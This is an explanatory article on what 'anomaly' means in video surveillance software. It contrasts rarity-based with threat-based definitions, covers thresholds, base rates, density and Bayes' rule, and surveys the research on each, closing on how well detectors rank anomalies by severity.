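# Rare or dangerous: two definitions of anomalous behavior in video surveillance

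## What is a video anomaly detector asked to find?

Video anomaly detection software scores each moment or region of a video for how anomalous it is, so that people need to watch only a small part of the footage. Its main use is surveillance of streets, shops, stations and campuses, where there are too few people to watch the screens. Sultani, Chen and Shah (2018), in *Real-world Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos*, describe "an unworkable ratio of cameras to human monitors". The people who do watch also get worse at it over time. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace that finding to laboratory studies from 1948 onward, in which observers missed more brief targets the longer they worked.

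The word "anomalous" has two meanings in video surveillance. Under the rarity definition, an event is anomalous if it seldom occurs or differs strongly from earlier footage. Under the threat definition, it is anomalous if it harms someone, breaks a law or signals coming harm. A man walking backwards down an empty sidewalk is anomalous by rarity but apparently harmless. Researchers often use the word in both senses. *The Evolution of Video Anomaly Detection* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines anomalies by their "significant statistical deviations" from normal patterns or by contradictions in meaning. It then lists armed fighting, which it classes as a high-risk behavior, alongside sudden stops and reverse motion.

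### From footage to alert

*Video Anomaly Detection*, a project page from Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories (MERL), describes a detector simple enough to follow by hand. A fixed camera films a street. The software divides the video into small blocks, each showing a patch of the picture about as tall as a person for ten frames, or less than a second. The patches overlap. For each block, the software computes features, which are numbers that summarize the type of object (a person, a car, a dog), the direction and speed of movement, and how much of the block stays still.

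Before the system goes live, the software runs over footage of ordinary activity and stores a small set of typical examples for each patch. These examples form a normality model, a model learned from footage that someone takes to be normal. When a new block comes in, the software finds the closest stored example for the same patch. The distance between the two is the anomaly score. If the score passes a threshold that somebody chose beforehand, the system raises an alert and a person looks at the clip.

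MERL uses the example of a jaywalker. In the patch of road where the person appears, the stored examples show stationary background and cars that are either parked or driving fast toward the lower right. The new block shows a person heading right at moderate speed. Even the closest stored example, most likely a car, is very different from this block, so the score is high. The calculation does not include danger. The same person would score low on the sidewalk. Someone walking there with a stolen laptop would presumably score low too, since the features record only the type of object and its motion.

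A high score is also not a probability. *From Offline to Periodic Adaptation for Pose-Based Shoplifting Detection* (Yao, Rashvand and colleagues, 2026), which used footage from a real store, points out that detectors like those it used, which analyze body poses, give uncalibrated scores. A score of 0.8 means only that a moment ranks above one with a score of 0.7, not that there is an 80% chance of theft. Some detectors rescale each video's scores to run from 0 to 1. *Generalized Video Anomaly Event Detection* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) warns that this guarantees a high-scoring stretch in every video, including one in which nothing happened.

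The newest detectors do not use a normality model. Instead, the developer asks a vision–language model, a general-purpose system that takes images and text together, whether a clip shows an anomaly. The answer still has to be converted into a number. Song and Lee (2026), in *A VLM Answer Is Not an Anomaly Score*, give the example of two clips for which the model puts the probability of "Yes" at 0.56 and 0.94. A system that keeps only the word records "Yes" for both and loses the information about which clip a guard should open first. This ordering matters because researchers usually grade detectors on it. In *Look Inside Each Video* (2026), Song and Lee observe that detectors with quite different training share one target, a score over time that should rank anomalous frames above normal ones.

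### What the threshold decides

A detector ranks footage, and the threshold someone picks determines how much of it must be reviewed. As Ramachandra and Jones (2019) describe in *Street Scene*, lowering any detector's threshold catches more anomalies but also flags more normal footage. This trade-off can be steep. In the neighboring field of wearable fall detection, *costream* (2025) reports that one method caught about 75% of falls at a threshold of 0.5, with roughly one false alarm every three hours. At a threshold of 0.07, it caught 94% of falls, with 3.4 false alarms an hour, about ten times as many.

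One way to set the threshold for an alert is by how many alerts staff can review. *Detecting bus delays and service anomalies in Niterói* (2026), a study of bus trips that uses no video, flags the top 5% of trips by score because that yields around 57 alerts a day, which an operator can review. The study calls this an "inspection budget" and acknowledges that it has no ground truth for judging whether 5% of trips really were anomalous. If a camera system's threshold is set this way, the number of alerts reflects how many clips people have time to review and doesn't measure how many dangerous events took place.

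Requiring a detector to catch nearly every anomaly can produce so many false alarms that a guard cannot use its output. Rashidi (2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, ran a deliberately simple detector on four public collections of footage and set the threshold so that it caught 90% of the anomalous frames. Even on cameras whose normal footage the detector already had, the median was 26,406 false alarms per hour of video, or per 36,000 frames. Rashidi counts each frame separately, whereas a working system would merge neighboring frames into one alert, and a better detector would raise fewer false alarms.

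### Two ways of training

Most detectors learn in one of two ways, and the choice largely settles which definition of anomaly they end up with.

Under normal-only training, developers collect footage they take to be normal, fit a normality model to it, and treat whatever departs from the model as anomalous. The literature variously calls this unsupervised, semi-supervised or one-class training. It is attractive because developers don't have to list the bad events in advance or find footage of them. The method builds in the rarity definition, sometimes with odd results. Liu and colleagues cite a well-known collection of campus footage in which riding a bicycle counts as abnormal only because the training footage contains no cyclists.

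Anomalies are rare relative to the normal footage, which somebody chooses. Ramachandra and Jones built Street Scene from a camera overlooking a two-lane street, and for training they kept only sequences in which people behaved properly, with cars legally parked or in their lanes, cyclists in the bike lane, and pedestrians on the sidewalk. Jaywalkers are anomalous in Street Scene because the researchers left them out of the training footage. The test footage has 61 instances of jaywalking in about two and three-quarter hours, or about one every three minutes. Those sequences may not be typical of the street, but jaywalking was not rare in them. Selecting the training clips this way built a rule about how people should behave into the detector. The same software trained on the camera's raw footage would have produced a different detector.

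The alternative is to train on footage labeled normal or anomalous. Sultani and colleagues gathered 950 videos of normal activity and 950 surveillance videos containing one or more of 13 kinds of event, including robbery, arson, assault, shoplifting and road accidents. They chose the 13 for their impact on public safety, so they were in effect using the threat definition. Marking exactly when each event happens takes a long time, so the training labels indicate only whether a video contains an anomaly somewhere, an approach called weakly supervised training. The model divides each video into segments and scores each one. Training adjusts the model until the highest score in an anomalous video exceeds the highest score in a normal one.

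Labels bring the score closer to what a security manager presumably wants, but Liu and colleagues note that a detector trained this way can distinguish only the events that someone specified beforehand. In a less common variant, developers supply a mixture of normal and abnormal videos without labels. According to *Sparse Reasoning is Enough* (2025), such methods often rely on the assumption that normal events dominate the mixture, which brings back the definition of anomalies as rare events.

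### Density

Formally, a rare observation is one with low density, meaning that a model places little probability near it. On a chart with one dot for each person who passed the camera last month, placed by speed and direction, most dots would cluster where people stroll along the sidewalk. A few, such as a sprinter or someone cutting diagonally across the road, would lie far from the rest. Density is high in the cluster and low around the outliers. Sultani and colleagues describe a family of older detectors that work in nearly this way, learning the distribution of normal motion and flagging patterns of low probability. MERL's distance to the nearest stored example is a rougher proxy for density.

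Density always depends on the features. If the features are speed and direction, a pickpocket who walks off at an ordinary pace falls in a dense region, close to many other pedestrians' data points. If a feature for hand movements is added, the same person might fall in a sparse region, or might not if many people on that street reach into bags.

### Rare, common, harmless, harmful

If each event is either rare or common on a given camera, and either harmless or harmful, there are four combinations.

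| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | A parking officer stops to ticket a car | A motorcyclist rides onto the sidewalk and hits someone |
| Common | Pedestrians walk along the sidewalk | Drivers speed past a school crossing every afternoon |

The two definitions agree on the pedestrians on the sidewalk and on the motorcyclist, so a detector built on either should give a sensible answer. They disagree on events that are rare but harmless or common but harmful.

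Street Scene includes one real instance of the parking officer, labeled as an anomaly, along with two instances of a person sitting on a bench. The label is correct under the rarity definition, but to the guard who opens the clip it is a false alarm. *Sparse Reasoning is Enough* attributes the high false-alarm rates of detectors trained without labels to rare but normal events like this. Rashidi writes that "Rarity is not threat" and argues that automated detection of "suspicious behavior" confuses the two.

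The speeding drivers cause the opposite failure. Unless someone edits them out of the normal footage, the normality model stores them as normal, and later speeding cars get low anomaly scores. This failure is harder to notice than a false alarm, because reviewers see the clip from a false alarm and can recognize the mistake, but they get no clip of a harm that scores as normal.

### Base rate

How much the harmless oddities matter depends on the base rate, which is the share of all events that are harmful. In most places with cameras, it is very low. In the store that Yao and colleagues studied, ten days of filming produced almost 20 million frames of normal shopping for the training set, while the security team could supply 53 samples of shoplifting from two years of surveillance logs. These figures do not give the base rate, since staff could log only the thefts they noticed, but they do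 show a large imbalance.

A low base rate can make most alerts false, even when the detector is accurate. Suppose a shop has 10,000 visits, ten of which involve theft, and its detector flags nine of the ten thieves and only 1% of the honest customers. It raises nine correct alerts and about 100 false ones, so roughly eleven of every twelve people whom staff check have done nothing wrong. If only one of the 10,000 visits involved theft, about one in a hundred alerts from the same detector would be correct.

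Training and test collections rarely have proportions like these. About half of Sultani and colleagues' training videos contain an anomaly. Yao and colleagues built test sets with nearly equal numbers of shoplifting and normal frames. In the four collections Rashidi used, the share of test frames labeled anomalous, harmful or not, ranges from 6% to 82%. Balanced footage is convenient for comparing detectors, but a shop manager needs the shop's own base rate to estimate how many honest customers staff will stop.

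## How have researchers defined an anomaly?

### Definitions from statistics

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) dates the first formal definitions of anomalies to the 19th century, when statisticians called them "discordant observations". The economist and statistician Francis Edgeworth used the term in 1887 for observations that appear to follow a different law of frequency from the rest of the data. If ten people measure the same table and one misreads the tape, that person's reading is discordant, and it matters to a statistician because it distorts the average.

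In 1980, the statistician Douglas Hawkins defined an outlier in terms of its cause, as an observation that differs so much from the others as "to arouse suspicions that it was generated by a different mechanism". Zohrevand and Glässer (2019) quote this as the general definition in *Should I Raise the Red Flag?*, their review of false alarms in software that watches computer systems for attacks.

Hawkins treats distance from the rest of the data only as evidence, which leads the analyst to suspect that a different mechanism produced the observation, as happened with the misread tape. In a shop, most of the footage shows people shopping, so theft counts as a different mechanism. A fire drill does too, so a different mechanism need not be harmful. The definition also misses a shoplifter who moves just as other customers do, since nothing in the footage arouses suspicion.

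*Anomaly Detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009), a survey covering many fields, defines anomalies as patterns in data that do not conform to a well-defined notion of normal behavior. This definition does not include the causes of an anomaly. Anyone who adopts it has to say what normal behavior is, which could be what most people do or what the rules allow.

Ruff and colleagues formalize a similar idea. They define an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality" and represent that concept as a probability distribution with density p⁺. An observation x is an anomaly if p⁺(x) ≤ τ, where the threshold τ is low enough that normal events rarely have a density below it.

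In practice, this is often the rarity definition, but p⁺ describes normal events, which may not be the same as everything that happens in front of the camera. If a city defines normal driving as driving within the speed limit, a speeding car has a density near zero under p⁺, even if half the drivers on that road speed. Ruff and colleagues allow for such cases, noting that a user may specify what counts as normal, as in law. More often, nobody knows the true p⁺ and developers estimate it from data, so whether an event counts as anomalous depends on which footage they chose, as it did for jaywalking in Street Scene. The formula is the same in every case, so a buyer cannot tell from it which definition of anomaly a detector uses.

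Some researchers separate anomalies from outliers and novelties, and Ruff and colleagues illustrate the difference with cats. If the normal data are cats, a dog is an anomaly because it comes from a different distribution, a rare breed such as the LaPerm is an outlier, and a new breed is a novelty. A guard could use the same distinction to separate a thief (an anomaly) from a parking officer writing a ticket (an outlier) and the first electric scooters on a sidewalk (a novelty). Ruff and colleagues nonetheless call all three anomalies, because the methods for finding them are essentially the same.

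They do distinguish low-level anomalies, such as a cut in a carpet's texture, from semantic anomalies, in which the thing shown is of a different kind. In their illustration of a dog among cats, a white cat is closer to the dog in raw pixels than to the other cats. Many threats are presumably semantic anomalies. Images of a man picking a lock may differ by very few pixels from images of a man using a key.

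### "Suspicious" anomalies

Security researchers had a practical reason to look for a narrower definition, since too many harmless alerts can lead administrators to ignore later ones. Zohrevand and Glässer find three meanings of "anomaly" in use. If anomalies are rare events, the user has to decide how rare an event must be. If they are distinct events, the user needs a measure of distance or density. If they are departures from what is normally expected, the user needs labeled normal data, and people who monitor networks often don't have it.

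Zohrevand and Glässer consider all three too limited. Attackers try to blend in with ordinary activity, and malicious events are common during some attacks. In a denial-of-service attack, which floods a server with requests, they can make up more than 30% of the data.

They define a "suspicious anomaly" as an event that meets two conditions. It must either have highly distinct features or belong to a cluster that nobody has observed before. It must also persist, or lie close to earlier suspicious cases, so that it is less likely to be noise. The second condition should remove many one-off oddities, but neither condition requires harm. A new backup program that copies thousands of files every night would meet both. The definition takes harm into account only through the earlier suspicious cases, and only if whoever collected them was looking for it.

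The same review defines malicious activities separately, as anomalies that adversaries cause to disrupt or physically harm a system. This definition adds intent and harm to the criteria, which cameras and network logs seldom record directly. It also makes every malicious act an anomaly, which fits poorly with the warning that attackers imitate normal behavior.

### Difference from training footage, or a list

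Researchers who train only on normal video define normal as whatever appears in the training footage. They don't have to collect anomalies, but Liu and colleagues point out that collecting every kind of normal event is laborious too. If the training footage comes from a dry week, the first crowd with umbrellas counts as an anomaly, even though nobody chose to classify umbrellas as abnormal.

Sultani and colleagues rejected the assumption that any deviation from learned patterns is an anomaly. They argued that describing all normal behavior is difficult or impossible, that the boundary between normal and anomalous is often ambiguous, and that the same behavior can be either one depending on the conditions. They also found the anomalies in earlier collections unrealistic. In one, the only anomaly is that people who are walking around start running. Another includes someone throwing paper.

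Their dataset, UCF-Crime, instead defines anomalies by a list, the 13 kinds of event that they chose for their impact on public safety:

- abuse, assault, fighting and shooting
- robbery, burglary, stealing and shoplifting
- arson, vandalism and explosion
- road accident
- arrest

The dataset itself does not group these events, and several overlap, such as stealing and shoplifting. Most fit the threat definition easily. Arrest fits less easily, because a lawful arrest is neither a crime nor an accident, although it suggests an earlier incident. The list does not include a person collapsing on a station platform.

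To find examples, ten trained annotators searched YouTube and LiveLeak, a video-sharing site, for phrases such as "car crash" and "road accident", and repeated the searches in other languages. They removed pranks, news footage, compilations, edited videos, handheld footage and videos in which the anomaly was unclear. In practice, an anomaly in UCF-Crime is an event of one of the 13 kinds, in a video that somebody uploaded, a text search could find and the annotators recognized as anomalous. This makes the labels consistent but excludes the unclear cases in which a guard might most want help.

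Sultani and colleagues criticize detectors built only for violence or only for traffic accidents because they cannot find anything else. Training on a list of 13 anomalies reduces that problem but does not remove it. Liu and colleagues say that this kind of training does not follow the basic assumptions of anomaly detection and is closer to ordinary two-way classification, in which software sorts examples into two known groups. They also consider its results more reliable than those of normal-only training, and its definition of anomaly closer to what people mean by the word. Missing some unlisted events in exchange for more reliable results is more reasonable for a shop concerned mainly with theft than for a site whose managers don't know what to expect.

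The list remains in use. *Weakly-Supervised Spatiotemporal Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes UCF-Crime as a dataset of real-world anomalies and evaluates its model against labels of one for every frame that contains an anomaly and zero for every other frame. A frame of shoplifting and a frame of a shooting are therefore both labeled one. The list separates harmful events from the rest but does not rank them by severity, so even a detector that reproduced the labels perfectly would not help a guard decide which of the two to attend to first.

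### Definitions that join both ideas

Surveys of the field have not settled on one definition of an anomaly. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Video Anomaly Detection*, write that there is "no unified and clear definition of anomalies of interest". In a footnote, they define an anomaly as anything in a video that deviates from "the normal or expected pattern of events". "Expected" can mean likely, as when people expect rain, or required, as when a school expects students to attend.

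Their comparison of datasets shows how much the working definition of an anomaly varies. By their count, the dataset in which people start running has one type of anomaly, Street Scene has 17, and their own has 55, of which 20 do not involve people. A good result on one of these datasets shows that a detector can find the anomalies it contains, so a reader has to look up what they were.

More recent definitions combine rarity and rules. *A Survey on Video Anomaly Detection via Deep Learning* (Alinezhad Noghre, Danesh Pazho and Tabkhi, 2025) defines an anomaly as atypical appearance or motion, or as typical patterns in contexts that "deviate from established norms". Its example of the second kind is riding a bicycle on a pedestrian-only sidewalk. "Norms" could mean either what people usually do there or what the rules allow. The survey also states that anomalies are rare "by definition". If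 people cycle on the sidewalk every day, their riding breaks the rule but is not rare, so it is an anomaly if "norms" means rules, but not if anomalies must be rare.

In *Human-Centric Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos Using YOLO-World and Spatio-Temporal Deep Learning*, Etemadi Naeen, Mohammadzade and Bagheri Shouraki (2025) write that an anomaly is generally anything that deviates from an established "pattern or rule". Their experiment is much narrower. They trained and tested their software on five UCF-Crime categories (normal footage, burglary, fighting, arson and explosion) and reported an average accuracy of 92.41%. That figure measures only how well the software sorts clips into those five groups, so it doesn't show whether the software can detect other departures from a pattern or most other broken rules.

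A definition that joins the two ideas with "or" is convenient for an author because it covers both the campus cyclist and the armed robber. It is less useful to someone labeling clips, because it also counts harmless oddities as anomalies. Heriot-Watt University's *Detecting anomalous behaviour in audio-video sensor networks* describes a research project that separates the two ideas. The project investigates how to classify behaviors as "normal or abnormal, safe or threatening". A labeler using those terms could mark the parking officer as abnormal but safe.

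### Behavior that no goal explains

In *Detecting inexplicable behaviour*, Dee and Hogg (2004) tried defining an anomaly by whether a person's path makes sense as an attempt to get somewhere, rather than by how often the behavior occurs or whether it is on a list of crimes. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which we explain what people do by the beliefs and desires we suppose they have. Dee and Hogg call behavior that fits no such explanation "inexplicable".

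Their software treats every exit from the scene as a possible goal. For a car park, it learned the exits from the start and end points of 200 recorded paths of people and cars. For an indoor foyer, Dee and Hogg marked the exits by hand. In both places they also drew the obstacles. The software then works through each person's path as follows:

1. In every frame, it checks how the person stands in relation to each exit. The person may be heading toward an exit in plain view, to within about 57 degrees either side, or heading away from it. The exit may also be out of view but reachable by turning one or two corners, or not reachable in that way at all.
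2. It follows how this relationship changes over time. Changes that bring the person closer to an exit are free, while changes that imply movement away from it add a cost to that exit.
3. It takes the exit with the lowest total cost as the likeliest explanation for the path.
4. It divides that cost by the number of frames, so that long walks do not score higher merely for being long. The result is the person's score.

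Someone who walks around a parked van and on to the gate gets a low anomaly score, because turning a corner is an acceptable part of the route. Someone who wanders back and forth between the cars keeps turning away from every exit, so even the best explanation for their path fits poorly. The main advantage over a normality model is that a new path can still make sense. If a van blocks the usual route and people walk around it, the method doesn't need earlier footage of that detour.

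Rarity still affects Dee and Hogg's method in one way. They note that the learned exits leave out some rarely used doors, so a person heading for one of them could seem to have no destination. They suggest using a longer training set or adding the doors by hand.

To test the scores, Dee and Hogg asked volunteers to imagine being a security guard and to rate how interesting each person's or vehicle's behavior was, from 1 to 5. Seven volunteers rated 269 paths from the car park, six of them performed by actors. Twelve rated 23 paths from the foyer, all performed by actors, including a fight and someone slumping to the floor. Dee and Hogg then compared the software's ordering of the paths with the volunteers', using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated.

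The software's correlation with the volunteers' average rating was 0.35 in the car park and 0.639 in the foyer. Both correlations are statistically significant, and one volunteer agreed with the average less closely than the software did. In most cases, though, the volunteers agreed with one another more than with the software. The weak car park correlation is the better guide to real use, because most of that footage shows ordinary people coming to work. In the foyer, the actors' behavior ranged from walking across the room to fighting, which may have made the clips easier to rank.

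The scores did not always match the volunteers' judgments. Drivers who parked in a roundabout way got high scores, but the volunteers disagreed about whether this was interesting. An ambulance got a low score because it moved in an ordinary way, but volunteers found it interesting simply because it was an ambulance.

The volunteers rated how interesting the behavior was, not how threatening, so none of this shows that inexplicable behavior is dangerous. A lost visitor looking for a car could easily be inexplicable. A thief who walks straight to a car and drives it out through the exit has a clear goal, so the path would presumably be easy for the software to explain. Dee and Hogg's method avoids flagging some harmless novelties that a normality model would flag, but it can still flag harmless behavior and miss crimes.

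### Two meanings of "normal"

Most definitions of anomaly depend on the word "normal", which is similarly ambiguous. Well before video detectors existed, the French philosopher of medicine Georges Canguilhem asked in *The Normal and the Pathological* whether an anomaly is the same thing as an abnormality, and whether color blindness is a pathological condition on a level with angina. He treats "anomaly" as a descriptive term for an irregularity and "abnormal" as an evaluative term for something judged against a value. A person whose heart lies on the right side of the chest has an anomaly but may be perfectly healthy.

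In this usage, the rarity definition describes anomalies and the threat definition describes abnormal events. Video researchers do not make this distinction. Alinezhad Noghre and colleagues, for example, give "abnormal event detection" as another name for video anomaly detection. Canguilhem would also have doubted that anyone can find out what is normal by counting. According to *Georges Canguilhem on Sex Determination*, he held that what people define as normal results from living beings constantly choosing and preferring some things over others.

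Psychologists have tested how people use the word. Bear and Knobe (2017), in *Normality*, recruited 92 people online and asked them about 20 quantities, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day. They randomly assigned each participant to estimate the average amount, the ideal amount or the normal amount. Nobody gave more than one kind of answer, so participants could not adjust one to fit another. These are the mean answers for five of the quantities:

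| Quantity | Average | Ideal | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television a day | 4.00 | 2.34 | 3.03 |
| Lies told a week | 24.25 | 2.75 | 8.43 |
| Percentage of students who cheat on an exam | 34.64 | 3.50 | 15.97 |
| Percentage of middle school students bullied | 27.59 | 2.31 | 27.26 |
| Money cheated on taxes | 604.56 | 136.45 | 636.60 |

The amount people considered normal fell between the average and the ideal for 14 of the 20 quantities (70%), whereas Bear and Knobe would expect a third by chance. For example, people thought that about 35% of students cheat on an exam but that 16% is normal, so they estimated the average amount of cheating to be higher than the normal amount.

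The average still had more influence than the ideal. It alone accounted for 93% of the variation in normal amounts across the 20 quantities, and adding the ideal raised this to 96%. Normal amounts of harmful behavior did not consistently combine the average and the ideal. The normal rate of bullying was almost the same as the average, and the normal amount of tax cheating was above the average. Bear and Knobe report that when they repeated the study with more people, three of the six exceptions again did not fall between the average and the ideal. They conclude that another factor must be involved.

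Those results are correlations, so Bear and Knobe also ran an experiment with an invented hunting tool called a "stagnar". They showed 302 people 100 pictures of stagnars for one second each, with a grade from A to F for how well each one worked for hunting. Some people saw mostly short stagnars and others mostly long ones, and the computer randomly chose the best length for each person. Participants then adjusted a slider to make either a normal stagnar or an average one.

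People who made a normal stagnar moved its length toward both the average and the best, and 47% chose a length between the two. People who made an average stagnar did not move it toward the best length and, if anything, moved it slightly away. So learning what is good changed what participants called normal, and the control group suggests that misremembering the average was not the reason. The effect was modest, since average and best length together explained only 15% of the variation in the normal lengths.

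In *The Average Isn't Normal*, Knobe (2022) argues from such research that people's ordinary notion of the normal includes value judgments, and that scientists' habit of using the statistical average is what needs explaining. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, say people detect anomalies by comparing what they see with predefined rules. Bear and Knobe's participants, however, seem to have considered both frequency and approval.

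None of the participants judged surveillance footage, so it is uncertain how far the findings apply to it. But they suggest a problem with asking annotators to collect "normal" clips without further instructions. On a road where most drivers speed a little, one annotator might follow that instruction by keeping the speeding cars because they are typical, and another by removing them because speeding is wrong.

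## When does ranking by rarity also rank by threat?

A detector trained on clips that annotators labeled normal gives its highest scores to events that rarely appear in those clips, whatever criterion the annotators used. A guard with time for 500 clips a day would therefore watch the 500 rarest events. Whether those events are also the most likely to be harmful depends on what harmful events look like, and a short derivation gives the condition.

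### The condition

Let f(x) be the density of all events, harmless and harmful together. Let q(x) be the density of harmful events alone. It describes the threat distribution, meaning how harmful events look and how often each kind occurs. Let π be the base rate, the share of all events that are harmful. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the probability that an event x is harmful:

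P(harmful | x) = π q(x) / f(x)

The fraction divides the number of harmful events that look like x by the number of all events that look like x. A detector that ranks by rarity uses 1 / f(x) instead. Since π is the same for every event, it doesn't affect the order, so the two rankings can differ only because of q(x).

If q(x) is constant, meaning that harmful events are spread evenly over everything that can happen, the two rankings are identical. A harmful event would then be as likely to look like a man strolling along the sidewalk as like a man riding a horse through a ticket hall. The stroller would still be the safer of the two, but only because so many harmless people stroll.

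The rankings can also agree under a somewhat weaker condition. Common kinds of event may include more harmful cases than rare kinds, as long as the number of harmful cases depends only on how common the kind is and rises proportionally more slowly than its frequency. For example, a kind of event that is four times as common as another might include twice as many harmful cases, so each event of that kind is half as likely to be harmful.

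If thieves behave exactly as everyone else does, q(x) equals f(x), every event has the same probability π of being harmful, and rarity gives no information about threat. If harmful events are more concentrated among the common kinds than harmless ones are, as might happen with pickpockets who work only in the densest crowds, ranking by rarity would put the safest events at the top.

Removing harmful events from the training footage does not solve this problem. The detector then learns the density of harmless events, close to what Ruff and colleagues call p⁺, but it still leaves out q(x). Dividing q(x) by that density would rank events in the same order as q(x) / f(x).

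### An invented day

Suppose a camera records 100,000 events in a day, 31 of them harmful. Walking close behind a stranger accounts for 30 of the harmful events, all of them thefts.

| Kind of event | Events | Harmful | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 98,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Walking close behind a stranger | 1,500 | 30 | 2% |
| Cycling | 400 | 0 | 0% |
| Walking a dog | 80 | 0 | 0% |
| Leaving a bag | 18 | 1 | 5.6% |
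| Carrying balloons | 2 | 0 | 0% |

Ranking by rarity uses all 500 alerts on balloons, bags, dogs and cyclists, in that order, and the guard catches one of the 31 harms. None of the thefts triggers an alert, because they all belong to the second most common kind of event.

Ranking each kind of event by the share that is harmful puts the 18 bags first. The other 482 alerts are for people walking close behind strangers, 2% of whom are thieves, so the guard catches about 9.6 thefts on average. Including the one harmful bag, the guard catches about 10.6 of the 31 harms.

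Ranking by rarity still does better than choosing 500 events at random, which would catch about 0.16 harms on average. Rarity would do much better if harm were spread evenly, with one harmful event of each kind. The rankings by rarity and by threat would then be the same, and 500 alerts would catch four of the six harms.

The second ranking requires knowing what share of each kind of event is harmful, and nobody has those figures for a real street. Even in the example, the share for bags comes from a single harmful bag, so a guard who calculated it on a day without one would get zero. The 10.6 is the most that anyone could expect to catch using these six categories, and a real system would have to use guesses for the shares.

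### The assumption inside the methods

Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, start from the common idea that anomalies are "not concentrated", whereas normal events cluster together. To make this precise, they measure the density h(x) of the data relative to a reference distribution µ. An event is anomalous if h(x) is at or below a threshold ρ. They emphasize that µ and ρ both help define what counts as an anomaly.

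They then show that finding anomalies in this sense is equivalent to a sorting task:

1. Take the real observations and label them as real.
2. Draw artificial observations from µ and label them as artificial, with ρ artificial observations for each real one.
3. Find the rule that best separates the two groups. The events that this rule classes as artificial are the anomalies.

The artificial observations therefore stand in for anomalies. If a developer could draw them from the threat distribution, h(x) would equal f(x) / q(x), and the events with the lowest values would be the most likely to be harmful. But Steinwart and colleagues point out that many popular algorithms implicitly take µ to be uniform, which spreads the artificial observations evenly over the range of possible data. One of their examples is nearest-neighbor density estimation, a close relative of MERL's distance to the nearest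 stored example. They accept that a uniform µ can seem reasonable without further knowledge, but say that other choices suit some situations better.

Ruff and colleagues call the uniform choice a "default uninformative prior", a starting assumption for someone who knows nothing about what anomalies look like. It implies that anomalies have no typical forms. They add that such assumptions are critical to the model, but researchers often leave them unstated. A better-informed assumption can improve detection if it is accurate. They give the examples of typical failures in industrial machines and known disorders in medicine. Shoplifting presumably has typical forms too, such as slipping goods into a bag.

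The assumption that harm is spread evenly makes least sense for raw video. Nearly all possible frames look like television static, as if every pixel's color had been chosen at random, so harm spread evenly over them would almost never involve a person. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) notes that, given enough data, a classifier trained to tell normal data from uniform noise does find the regions of low density. In theory, estimating those regions directly should work better than adding the extra task of telling data from noise. But the paper's experiments suggest that this advantage does not extend to deep neural networks for images when the anomalous examples are natural images. An even spread of harm is easier to imagine over a few features, such as speed and direction, but someone has to choose those features.

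### Rarity depends on what the software measures

Suppose a camera watches an 8-meter stretch of corridor, and speeds of 0.5 and 4 meters a second have equal density. Someone dawdling and someone running are then equally rare. If the system instead records how long each person takes to cross the scene, the dawdler takes 16 seconds and the runner takes 2. Each measurement can be calculated from the other using the corridor's length, but the dawdler's density is now 64 times lower than the runner's.

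This happens because converting speed to crossing time stretches some parts of the scale more than others. Speeds within 0.01 meters a second of 0.5 correspond to crossing times that span about 0.64 seconds, while speeds within 0.01 of 4 correspond to a span of only 0.01 seconds. Equal numbers of people are therefore spread thinly over long crossing times and packed together at short ones.

The time to cross a scene of length L at speed v is t = L / v, so the density of t is the density of v multiplied by v² / L. Since v² is 0.25 for the dawdler and 16 for the runner, this factor is 64 times as large for the runner. A third developer who recorded the square of the speed would instead find the runner's density to be one-eighth of the dawdler's.

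Le Lan and Dinh (2020) propose in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that, with unlimited data, re-expressing the measurements without losing information should not change whether a detector flags an event. Density-based methods violate this principle even when they use the true density. Re-expressing the measurements can make the densities equal almost any set of scores chosen for the events. It can also give every event the same density, so that no event is rarer than another.

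One of their examples is an image in which nearly all the pixels are close to black and a few are white. Most viewers would pick out the white pixels as anomalies, but the density method picks out a particular dark gray.

Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that, as far as they know, people rarely choose features to mislead a detector. They worry more about changes that nobody fully tracks, such as how a camera's sensor responds to color and how software then processes the image. A developer who measures speed because speed matters at that site has a reason for the choice, and the proof shows only that this reason cannot come from the data.

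Their proofs apply to continuous measurements such as speed, but they note that a similar problem arises when a developer divides events into categories. In the invented day, suppose the software counts close following separately on ten stretches of sidewalk, each with 150 cases and three thefts, and leaves the other categories unchanged. Each of the ten new categories is rarer than cycling. After the balloons, bags and dogs, ranking by rarity now assigns its last 400 alerts to people walking close behind strangers. With the same events on the street, it catches about eight thefts and the harmful bag, for a total of about nine harms instead of one.

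A ratio of two densities avoids the problem with units. Changing from speed to crossing time multiplies q(x) and f(x) by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio, so the probability of harm stays the same. Le Lan and Dinh consider such ratios more promising than density alone, but note that using them still requires an explicit guess about how anomalies are distributed.

### Do worse events get higher scores?

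So far, every harm has counted equally. A security manager would presumably care more about a bomb in a bag than about 30 stolen phones, and would want the score to reflect severity as well as probability. Several studies, mostly outside surveillance, have tested whether anomaly scores reflect both.

*Are Anomaly Scores Telling the Whole Story?* (Cao, Trinh and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark built from six collections of still images: chest X-rays, retinas, skin, two sets of manufactured goods, and dogs. Each collection has four to seven severity levels, from normal to most severe. Ten conventional detectors learned only from normal images. Four vision–language models instead received a description of the task, three normal images and the image to be judged, whose severity they scored from 0 to 100.

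The main measure was the C-index, the share of pairs of images from different severity levels in which the more severe image gets the higher score. Guessing would give 50%. Averaged over the six collections, the best conventional detector reached 76.1%, GPT-4o 81.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 79.8%.

These averages make the conventional detectors look better at judging severity than they are, because many of the pairs contain a normal image and an anomalous one. On the skin images, PatchCore, a detector that compares each image with stored normal examples, separated healthy skin from lesions perfectly and had a C-index of 76.6%. Given the number of images at each level, a detector that separated them perfectly but ranked the lesions at random would reach about 75.6%. PatchCore therefore ranked only about 52% of the pairs correctly when comparing benign, precancerous and cancerous lesions with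 one another. The same calculation gives about 65% for the best conventional detector and 71% for GPT-4o.

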